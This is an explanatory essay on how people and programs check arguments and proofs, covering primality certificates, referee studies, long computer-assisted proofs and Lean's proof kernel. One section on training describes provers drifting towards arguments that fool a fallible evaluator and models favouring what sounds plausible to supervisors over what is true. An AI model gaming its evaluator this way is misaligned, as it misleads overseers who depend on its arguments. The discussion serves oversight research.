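# Argument and proof evaluators: checking machine-generated arguments and making them checkable by people

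## What an argument evaluator is asked to decide

An argument evaluator is anything that judges whether an argument made by another person or system establishes its conclusion. Examples include a mathematician who referees a paper for a journal, a computer program that accepts or rejects proofs by fixed rules, and an AI model that marks written solutions to exam problems. Interest in how arguments are evaluated has grown because AI systems now produce arguments faster than people can read them, including some on problems that had been open for decades.

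The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between the two, so "All primes are odd; 2 is prime; therefore 2 is odd" is valid even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. Many arguments outside mathematics can make their conclusions likely but not certain, as when a prosecutor argues that the defendant's guilt best explains the evidence. Evaluators of such arguments need standards other than validity. One proposal, *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, scores an argument partly by predicting whether people would agree with each step.

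A proof is an argument that starts from statements its readers already accept, such as axioms and earlier theorems, and reaches its conclusion by valid steps. Mathematicians usually leave out the small steps and rely on the reader to supply them. A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language exact enough for a program to check. One such language is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The person or system that produces an argument is called the prover. An evaluator that is paired with a prover in a training scheme or protocol is called a verifier.

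### Four questions behind one verdict

Someone who reports that an argument "checks out" may mean any of four things:

- the conclusion follows from the premises;
- the premises are true;
- the conclusion answers the question that somebody asked;
- a person can confirm all this.

The argument about the number 2 is valid but starts from a false premise. This rarely causes trouble in pure mathematics, where nearly everyone accepts the same axioms, but it matters a great deal in other fields. A valid proof that a bridge will stand doesn't establish that it will if the proof assumes the wrong strength for the steel. An argument can also be valid, with true premises, and still prove the wrong thing. For example, a student asked to prove that 131 is prime might correctly prove only that it is odd.

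Whether a person can confirm the argument is a different sort of question, because the answer depends on the person. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes two examples. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the result entered the literature within weeks. In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a formal proof in Lean. These came with a much stronger guarantee that the conclusion follows from the premises. Yet four weeks later people were still arguing over whether one of them settled the conjecture it addressed. As far as Kallel and El Louadi could tell from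 the public record, no qualified specialist had read the 223 lines of that result's formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean) and said what they mean.

Two cases from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that a program can answer one of the four questions perfectly and leave another entirely unresolved.

### A certificate that 131 is prime

People can judge some arguments they could not have found, because checking sometimes takes far less work than finding. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes how Frank Cole showed a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Cole had needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors. To convince the audience, he silently wrote out the multiplication of 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, which took a few minutes.

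A pair of factors certifies that a number is composite. It is less obvious what could certify that a number has no factors, and Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate too. For 131 it consists of the number 2 and the factorization of 130, which is one less than 131:

130 = 2 × 5 × 13

The reader divides 130 by each of its prime factors, 2, 5 and 13, to get 65, 26 and 10, then finds the remainder when 2 raised to each of these exponents is divided by 131. The reader can avoid writing out the large powers by replacing each intermediate result with its remainder.

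| Power of 2 | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 1,024 = 7 × 131 + 107 | 107 |
| 2^13 | 107 × 8 = 856 = 6 × 131 + 70 | 70 |
| 2^26 | 70 × 70 = 4,900 = 37 × 131 + 53 | 53 |
| 2^52 | 53 × 53 = 2,809 = 21 × 131 + 58 | 58 |
| 2^65 | 58 × 70 = 4,060 = 30 × 131 + 130 | 130 |
| 2^130 | 130 × 130 = 16,900 = 129 × 131 + 1 | 1 |

Dividing 2^130 by 131 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 2^65, 2^26 and 2^10 by 131 leaves 130, 53 and 107. These remainders prove that 131 is prime.

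Let d be the smallest positive exponent for which the remainder is 1. The remainders repeat every d steps, so the exponents that leave remainder 1 are exactly the multiples of d. One of them is 130, so d divides 130. If d were smaller than 130, then 130/d would be a whole number greater than 1, so it would be divisible by 2, 5 or 13. Then d would divide 65, 26 or 10, and that exponent would leave remainder 1. The table rules this out, so d is 130.

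It follows that the first 130 powers of 2 all leave different remainders, none of them 0. The only nonzero remainders are the numbers from 1 to 130, so each of them is the remainder of some power of 2. Suppose that 131 were a × b, with a and b both smaller than 131. Each would be the remainder of a power of 2, so their product would leave the same remainder as a power of 2, which is never 0. But their product is 131, which leaves 0 when divided by 131, so no such a and b exist.

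Nothing in this depends on how the prover came by the number 2. It could have been a lucky guess.

A certificate is unnecessary for 131, since trial division by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 is enough to show that it is prime. Certificates are more useful for larger numbers. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI model show that 474,397,531 is prime, which by trial division would mean testing divisors up to about 21,781. The model's certificate consisted of the factorization of 474,397,530, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and the base 46,305,020. Pratt had certified the same prime in 1975 with base 2. A reader can check either certificate with the same few calculations, whether a mathematician or a machine found it. In general, a certificate for a prime p needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines, or some 4,000 for a prime of 300 digits, which is far too large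 for trial division. Finding the certificate can be very hard, because the prover has to factor p − 1.

### When checking stops being cheap

Many tasks lack this asymmetry. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists tasks with and without it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet invented in a minute may take years to test.

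The certificate for 131 is easy to check because it is short and contains everything needed to check it. A long argument is harder to check. If an argument has 10,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong, a reader who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error and will otherwise see only correct reasoning. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that people debating physics questions could build arguments of roughly this sort for false answers, with a flaw that neither side could locate. An AI system's argument may also be short only in the terms the AI itself uses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the same computation, spelled out in steps that a person can judge, can be too long for the AI to write down.

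Informal arguments are hard to check for a different reason. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a prose paper puts a network of claims into a linear order that reads well and omits assumptions that would be tedious to list. The reader has to reconstruct these assumptions before checking anything, which is part of the prover's work.

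Formal proof seems to remedy both, since the prover must write everything down and a program does not get tired. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) raises two objections. The first is that formalizing an informal proof often takes more effort than writing the original proof. The second is that if an AI writes a formal proof too long to inspect, people are back to trusting the AI. The first objection was fair in February, but OpenAI's ten formal proofs in August suggest that it is weakening. The second seems overstated, because a proof checker can check a formal proof of any length, so nobody has to take the AI's word that the conclusion follows. People still have to read the formal statement, and for most arguments in law, medicine or politics nobody knows how to write one.

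### Soundness, completeness and the two errors

An evaluator can accept a bad argument or reject a good one. It is sound if it never accepts an invalid argument, and complete if it accepts every valid argument of the kind it handles. Human readers and AI models are fallible, so for them soundness means that they rarely accept an invalid argument. (Philosophers also call an *argument* sound when it is valid and its premises are true. That is a separate use of the word.)

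Primality certificates can illustrate both errors. The factors listed in a certificate must be prime, so Pratt's full system also requires a certificate for each factor, down to 2. A checker that skips this requirement is unsound. For example, a prover could submit the number 85 with base 4 and the "prime factorization" 84 = 6 × 14. When divided by 85, 4^84 leaves a remainder of 1, while 4^14 and 4^6 both leave 16. Every remaining test passes, and the checker certifies 85 as prime even though it equals 5 × 17.

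A checker that accepts only certificates with base 2 is sound but incomplete. It never certifies a composite number, but it also never certifies the prime 7, because 2^3 = 8 already leaves remainder 1 on division by 7. It rejects even a valid certificate for 7 with base 3, so its rejection is no evidence that 7 is composite. Pratt proved that the full system, which allows other bases, is both sound and complete, and *Pratt Certificate* contains a computer-checked version of that proof.

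An evaluator can trivially be sound by rejecting every argument, or complete by accepting every one. A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested AI models on 50 very long proofs, nine of which contained one planted error. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 82% without catching any of the errors. One of the strongest models of last spring scored 69%. Since only nine proofs contained errors, at least six of its roughly fifteen mistakes must have been rejections of correct proofs.

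A judge may correctly reject a flawed proof by luck, after objecting to a step that was fine. That judge will probably not do as well on the next proof. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) complain in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on AI oversight measures whether the judge reached the right verdict, but rarely whether the judge found the actual error.

### Being correct and being accepted

Much of the current work on evaluators concerns language models. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most AI systems that write proofs and essays on request are language models.

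Developers improve AI models further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the model to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and this is a large part of why AI companies care about evaluators.

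When the score is an evaluator's verdict, training rewards a prover for getting its arguments accepted. The accepted arguments are the valid ones as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a bad argument, that argument gets the same reward as a good one, and may be much easier to produce. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad argument in a hundred. A prover that tries a thousand bad arguments gets about ten accepted, and training makes it produce more like those ten. The error rate then rises even though the evaluator hasn't changed. This can happen without the prover intending to deceive. With the careless checker above, it would drift towards certificates like the one for 85.

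Barnes and Christiano expect that when humans are the judges, the reward will favour whatever "sounds plausible to human supervisors" over what the model has best reason to believe. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it is hard to see what could prevent the problem except a better evaluator. A formal proof checker is the extreme case because it "cannot be flattered", as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it. However, according to the same paper, formats strict enough to check may exclude valid ideas that are hard to formalize.

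Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want good evaluators because people increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced. If a model recommends a plan, its operators need to know what the plan would do, including any effects they would not like, and the model's own argument may be their only way to find out. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

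## How people check proofs, and how often they disagree

For most of history, only other mathematicians checked a mathematician's proofs. Mathematicians still referee nearly everything that mathematics journals publish, so how well they check proofs is the obvious baseline for judging a machine that does the same.

It isn't obvious what people are checking for when they check a proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, for whom a proof is rigorous if somebody has written it out, or could, as a formal proof from the axioms of set theory. Almost nobody does this, because a proof with every step would be too long to take in (Greiffenhagen 2024, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*). In practice the reader has to decide whether the missing steps exist.

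### Reading line by line

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematics professors at an American university think aloud as they read short arguments in number theory. He presented four of the eight arguments as students' work and the other four as journal submissions.

Seven of the professors began with the overall plan. They looked at what the argument assumed and worked out whether it was a direct proof, a proof by contradiction or a proof by cases. If the plan was hopeless, they stopped there. One professor rejected an argument at its second line because that line assumed what was to be proved.

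The professors then went through the lines, and Weber counted 225 occasions on which one of them read a claim that could be right or wrong. They accepted 122 of these claims immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6. On the other 77 occasions, they hesitated and then found a reason to go on. They constructed something that would itself pass as a proof of the step in only 15 of those 77 cases, settled for an informal reason in 33, and relied on examples in 19.

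Some of the examples provided little evidence. One professor needed to know that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. Another tested a formula on the number 8, although the argument at that point concerned only numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Both claims are true. Weber suggests that the professors may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or may have wanted only high confidence before reading on. His data can't distinguish between these explanations. Nobody in the study spent more than 20 minutes on a proof, which is far less than a referee would.

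Experts' descriptions of how they read proofs can also be unreliable. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) distinguishes zooming in (filling the gaps between one line and the next) from zooming out (asking whether the main blocks of the argument fit together). Several professors in Weber's research said that they zoom out first. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) by tracking the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. Someone who skims a proof first should reach the last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading time. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed no initial scan.

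These proofs were only a few lines long, so there was little to skim, and people may well read a 50-page paper differently. The mathematicians jumped between lines about 50% more often than the students, which was the clearest mark of expertise. Most of the extra jumps were between neighbouring lines, and Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason connecting one line to the next. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas.

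### Reading a research paper

Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, most of them editors of mathematics journals. They said refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Because the work is slow, most journals ask only one referee to check correctness. Many editors said they don't read line by line. They look for the steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves, study those closely and pass over whatever looks routine. Some referees admit in their reports that they didn't check everything.

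Referees also consider who wrote the paper. A well-known author gets the benefit of the doubt, at least within their specialty, while a recent PhD gets a closer reading. Six of Weber's eight professors said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes famous people's errors easier to miss. In the first half of 2026, software from Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for formal mathematics, flagged a gap in a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), the Harvard economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called his colleagues about the gap, and they replied that it made sense because "Aumann knows this". Referees can't rely on reputation in this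 way when checking a proof from a new AI model, because it has no track record.

### The same proof, different verdicts

Inglis and Alcock reused five of Weber's arguments and added one from calculus. The table gives the number of readers in each group who called each argument valid. Four of the arguments are attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too.

| Argument | Mathematicians, 2008 (8) | Mathematicians, 2012 (12) | Undergraduates, 2012 (18) |
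|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3: muddled split into odd and even cases | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3: assumes the conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1: one false step | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Divisibility by 3: by contradiction, awkwardly written | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3: no reason given for one step | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 6 | 11 |

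The mathematicians rejected the three arguments that contained outright errors in all 60 verdicts. The false step in the argument about primes is easy to miss. It is the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3.

The mathematicians disagreed about arguments that left something out. One of these arguments relied on the step "n × n = 3x, thus 3 divides n." The step is correct, but only because 3 is prime. (The number 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 without dividing 6.) All eight professors in Weber's study noticed that a standard theorem fills the gap, namely that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. They disagreed about whether a student in an introductory course could use that theorem without citing it. Two called the proof valid, five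 called it invalid, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned.

The objections to the calculus argument were similar. One mathematician couldn't tell how the author defined the logarithm, but added "I bet it works". Another thought the argument was probably valid, with many hidden assumptions.

Readers may disagree about a proof because some overlook problems that others see, or because they see the same things and apply different standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Inglis and colleagues then showed those who had accepted it a reason that others had given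 for rejecting it. Most didn't change their verdict. If they had only missed a flaw, more of them should have changed their minds, so different standards seem the better explanation, although stubbornness would produce the same result.

Disagreement on this scale may not be typical. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), agreement on the three conventional ones was above 98%, while 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted a proof by picture. *Rigour and proof* starts from the puzzle of why mathematicians are so good at settling disputes about validity.

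These findings fit together if mathematicians rarely disagree about whether a step is true and more often disagree about whether the author has given enough detail. The second kind of dispute is easier to settle, because a reader can ask for more. Asking is reasonable because, as Greiffenhagen points out, the gaps that make a proof readable can also hide serious errors.

### Three proofs too long to referee

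The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that this map must contain at least one of roughly 1,500 patterns of regions, but also that it can't contain any of them. If it contained one, they could replace that pattern with something smaller, colour the resulting map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. So no map needs five colours.

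The second part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could have checked it by hand. The first part was mostly human work. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of it and found a significant mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the proof, gave up and wrote a simpler one, which used 633 patterns and still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

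The Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

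Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, and in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to prove the whole result formally, including the calculations. He and about twenty collaborators finished it in August 2014. They formalized a reworked version of the proof, so Flyspeck settled the conjecture but didn't fully check the text that the referees had read.

Unlike those two proofs, which computers made hard to read, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is hard to read because people wrote so much of it. Mathematicians use groups to study symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group, and the mathematics magazine Plus summarizes the list as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, put the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100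 authors.

Leading group theorists declared the proof of the classification of finite simple groups complete in the early 1980s, although one large case still rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with more than 1,000 pages. They later wrote a 350-page overview of the whole proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Scientific American called this overview the short version. Lyons and Solomon were also leading a project to rewrite the proof itself, which was still only partly done when Thomas (2015) described it in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

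In a 2024 discussion on the Lean community forum, one user thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalize the classification of finite simple groups and suggested it as a challenge for AI. On October 26, 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had formalized the proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned about 15,000 pages of human proof into a computer-checked one in 24 days. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, had taken 11 years. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and none invalidated the theorem.

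### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko discussed the first of these cases in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). As Weber summarizes his view, a proof must convince mathematicians, be formalizable in axiomatic set theory, and be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can understand it. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's computer work. People who accept it trust that the machine ran correctly, and their grounds for that trust are empirical, as in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means.

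Tymoczko imagined Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues eventually stop asking for arguments and write "Simon says" instead of giving a proof. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although he granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. In Teller's view, a valid argument remains valid when nobody can read it, and a computer gives people a better way of checking one that is too long to read. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in the same year that ordinary proofs already depend on empirical evidence, since anyone who does a long calculation by hand trusts that they made no mistakes.

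Teller seems right about validity, but that leaves the question of what people are entitled to believe. The classification of finite simple groups is awkward for Tymoczko here because he can't blame a computer for making the proof hard to survey. If one person must be able to survey the whole proof, the classification was never a proof. If a community may survey it in pieces, each member accepts most of it on the word of more than a hundred colleagues, which is the same appeal to authority as in Tymoczko's "Simon says" example. A defender of Tymoczko can answer that somebody understood each piece and could explain it on request, whereas nobody understands a computer's thousand hours of case-checking in that way. That difference matters for how well people understand the theorem, but much less for whether anyone has proved it.

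The Kepler case also favours Teller. Flyspeck removed the referees' doubt without making the proof surveyable, by changing what people had to trust from programs that Hales had written for this one problem to proof checkers that many people use for many problems. Forty years after Tymoczko asked his question, though, more than a third of the mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's survey still didn't accept the computer-assisted proof.

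### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, teach it, simplify it, and use the theorem in their own work. If the theorem is false, it will sooner or later conflict with something else. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were attacking the plan to prove computer programs correct. They thought such proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to retell, and so could never earn the same confidence.

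The claim about mathematicians holds up fairly well. Greiffenhagen's editors don't think that a referee's approval settles much, and they expect the community to find the errors in any paper that matters. But a bad proof of a true theorem doesn't conflict with other results, so it can survive for decades. In 2024 the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir was helping to formalize a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby that part of modern geometry depends on. He noticed that Roby had left out a symbol in one line, which made the proof fail. According to Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit*, someone else had later proved the theorem another way. Fifty years of teaching didn't expose the gap in Aumann's proof either. The social process appears to be much better at testing conclusions than at checking the arguments for them, which evaluators have to do.

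Their prediction about formal proofs did worse. They were right that nobody would read such proofs for pleasure. When Axiom Math formalized the Stacks Project, an online reference work centred on algebraic geometry, 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Yet mathematicians believe formal proofs anyway. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked specialists in formalization to check one of his own proofs. Nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, and half a year later the specialists confirmed that it was correct. This kind of belief still depends on a social process, but people use, test and argue about the proof checker instead of the proof.

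### What the reader gets out of it

Mehta also reports that OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in a single month. At eight to ten hours each, a human referee would need about 6,000 to 7,000 hours, or three to four years of full-time work, to read them all once. That reading would probably catch the gross errors but, judging by the history of the classification, miss many small ones. The referee would also still be taking the cited results on trust.

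The referee would also learn a lot of mathematics. All eight professors in Weber's study said that they read proofs for more than correctness, and three said they often care less about validity than about the ideas. When one of them already believes a result in a journal paper, he reads the proof only if he hopes for some insight.

A proof that explains a theorem to one mathematician may well not explain it to another. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed 112 mathematicians a short geometric proof from a collection whose editors had called it "simply the best". One group of 51 found it beautiful, precise and useful, and another group of 36 gave it low ratings on all three. These ratings are relevant to explanation because Inglis and Aberdein had found in earlier work that mathematicians tend to call a proof explanatory when they also find it useful, precise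 and uncomplicated.

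## How a proof checker decides that a formal proof is valid

A formal proof includes every step, so a program can check it by calculation. Physicists do something similar when they work out the units on both sides of an equation and reject the equation if the units differ. Lean works out a "type" for the whole proof and compares it with the theorem. Types carry far more detail than units, so a match is enough to establish the theorem. Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant, works in much the same way.

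### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types. In Lean, the number 3 has type Nat, short for natural number, and a function that doubles a natural number has type Nat → Nat. An expression that has a type is called a term.

Lean also treats every statement as a type, and every proof of that statement as a term of the type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a real number ρ, which has type ℝ. A proof that ρ is less than 1 has type ρ < 1. A statement that nobody can prove, such as Lean's standard False, is a type with no terms.

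Each way of building a statement corresponds to a way of building a type:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that turns any n into a proof for that n.
- A proof that some number has a property is a number together with a proof that it has the property. To show that 3 is odd, Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, supply the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

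### The proof that "A and B" implies "B and A"

Freer and Subramanian also prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", which makes a good example because the proof is obvious to a person. In symbols the statement is A ∧ B → B ∧ A. A proof is a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves:

fun (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)

The word "fun" introduces a function, and h is its input, a proof of A ∧ B. And.left and And.right extract the two halves of a pair, and And.intro makes a new pair. Lean's library supplies all three. (The theorem holds for any statements A and B, so the complete term also takes A and B as inputs. It is simpler to treat them as fixed.)

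The part of Lean that makes the decision is a small program called the kernel. It first checks that the statement is a type at all, then works out the type of the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, sets out the rules. This proof needs four of them:

- **Name:** a name from the library has the type that the library records for it.
- **Variable:** a variable has the type that the term declares for it.
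- **Application:** if f has type X → Y and x has type X, then f x has type Y. If x has some other type, the kernel stops with an error.
- **Function:** to find the type of "fun (x : X) => body", the kernel supposes that x has type X and finds the type of the body. If that is Y, the function has type X → Y.

| Step | Term | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | A ∧ B | Variable |
| 2 | And.right | A ∧ B → B | Name |
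| 3 | And.right h | B | Application |
| 4 | And.left | A ∧ B → A | Name |
| 5 | And.left h | A | Application |
| 6 | And.intro | B → A → B ∧ A | Name |
| 7 | And.intro (And.right h) | A → B ∧ A | Application |
| 8 | And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h) | B ∧ A | Application |
| 9 | fun (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h) | A ∧ B → B ∧ A | Function |

The type in step 6 means that And.intro takes a proof of B, then a proof of A, and returns a proof of B ∧ A. The type in step 9 is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

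Now suppose the prover doesn't swap the halves and writes And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h). And.intro works for any two statements, so the full term has to specify which two, though Lean usually hides this. Where the check fails depends on what the term specifies. If it specifies B and then A, as in step 6, the first proof given to And.intro must be a proof of B. But And.left h has type A, so the application rule fails at step 7 and the kernel rejects the term.

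If the term specifies A and then B, every step passes, and the whole term has type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, so it is a valid proof of a different theorem. The kernel compares that type with A ∧ B → B ∧ A, finds that they differ, and rejects the proof. It does this even though A ∧ B and B ∧ A are logically equivalent, because it doesn't search for an argument connecting them. The prover must supply that argument.

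The kernel calculates when it checks whether two types match. Lean's library has a term called rfl that proves any statement of the form x = x. It also proves 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel computes 2 + 2 and is left with 4 = 4. The kernel can confirm in the same way that 2^130 leaves remainder 1 on division by 131, as the primality certificate for 131 requires. It also replaces defined names with their definitions where necessary. Types that match after these steps are called "definitionally equal".

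No program can decide every question of definitional equality under Lean's official rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that Lean's checker is therefore incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid proofs, although the prover can usually get around this by spelling out the difficult step. Rejecting a valid proof creates some extra work, but a checker that accepted invalid proofs would be useless.

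### Who writes the term

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They usually give Lean a series of commands, called tactics, that build the term. The user starts with the statement as a goal, and each tactic either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. In the example, the tactic "constructor" splits the goal B ∧ A into two goals, B and A. The user then proves B with h.right and A with h.left, and Lean reports that no goals remain. The resulting term is the same as the handwritten one.

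Some tactics search extensively. Lean's developers describe one called grind, which collects known facts on a virtual whiteboard, merges expressions it can show to be equal, and runs several specialized solvers on the result. Language models can write proofs too. In the usual arrangement, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes it, the model is given the current goal and the available assumptions and proposes a tactic or a complete term. Lean's response then shows whether the proof has progressed.

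The verdict doesn't depend on any of this software being reliable. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A model that invents a theorem or misapplies a real one wastes time, but it doesn't get a false result accepted. Freer and Subramanian compare proof terms to the certificates used in cryptography.

### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

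*Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the principle behind this design, the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant satisfies the criterion if it produces proof terms in a small language that a relatively small kernel can check, however complicated the search for the proof was. Someone deciding whether to believe the proof can then ignore bugs in the search. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work on Automath, an early proof-checking system, in the 1960s.

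Because the checker is small, sceptics can write their own. Lean can export a proof and everything it depends on to a file, and an outside program can check that file without using any of Lean's code. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, writing such a program is "not an afternoon project", but a dedicated amateur can do it.

Other proof assistants use a design from LCF, a system that Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. In these systems "theorem" is a protected type of data, and only a few functions in the kernel can create a theorem. Each function carries out one rule of logic. The swap proof would take five calls:

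1. Assume A ∧ B.
2. Take the right half, which gives the theorem "B, assuming A ∧ B".
3. Take the left half, which gives "A, assuming A ∧ B".
4. Combine them into "B ∧ A, assuming A ∧ B".
5. Turn the assumption into a condition, which gives "A ∧ B implies B ∧ A".

A user can write any program to decide which functions to call. A bad program may prove a useless theorem or none, but it can't create a false one, because the programming language allows only those functions to make theorems.

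An LCF system can discard the steps of a proof once it has derived the theorem, which saves memory. Anyone who doubts the theorem must rerun the program or modify the system to record its steps. They must also trust the programming language to protect the theorem type. Hales's Flyspeck project used two systems with this design, HOL Light and Isabelle, so the design works for very large proofs. The de Bruijn approach seems better suited to proofs from an untrusted AI, since other people can check the finished proof without running any code that the AI wrote.

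### What people still have to trust

Someone who accepts a Lean proof is relying on Lean's logic, the axioms, the kernel's code, and the compiler and hardware that run it.

If Lean's rules allowed anyone to construct a term of type False, they would allow a proof of every statement, because False implies everything. Any proof that this can't happen must assume something that Lean can't prove, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's logic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency.

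The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can't prove that Lean is consistent. Lean can prove that ZFC is consistent, so if ZFC could prove Lean's consistency, it could also prove its own, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

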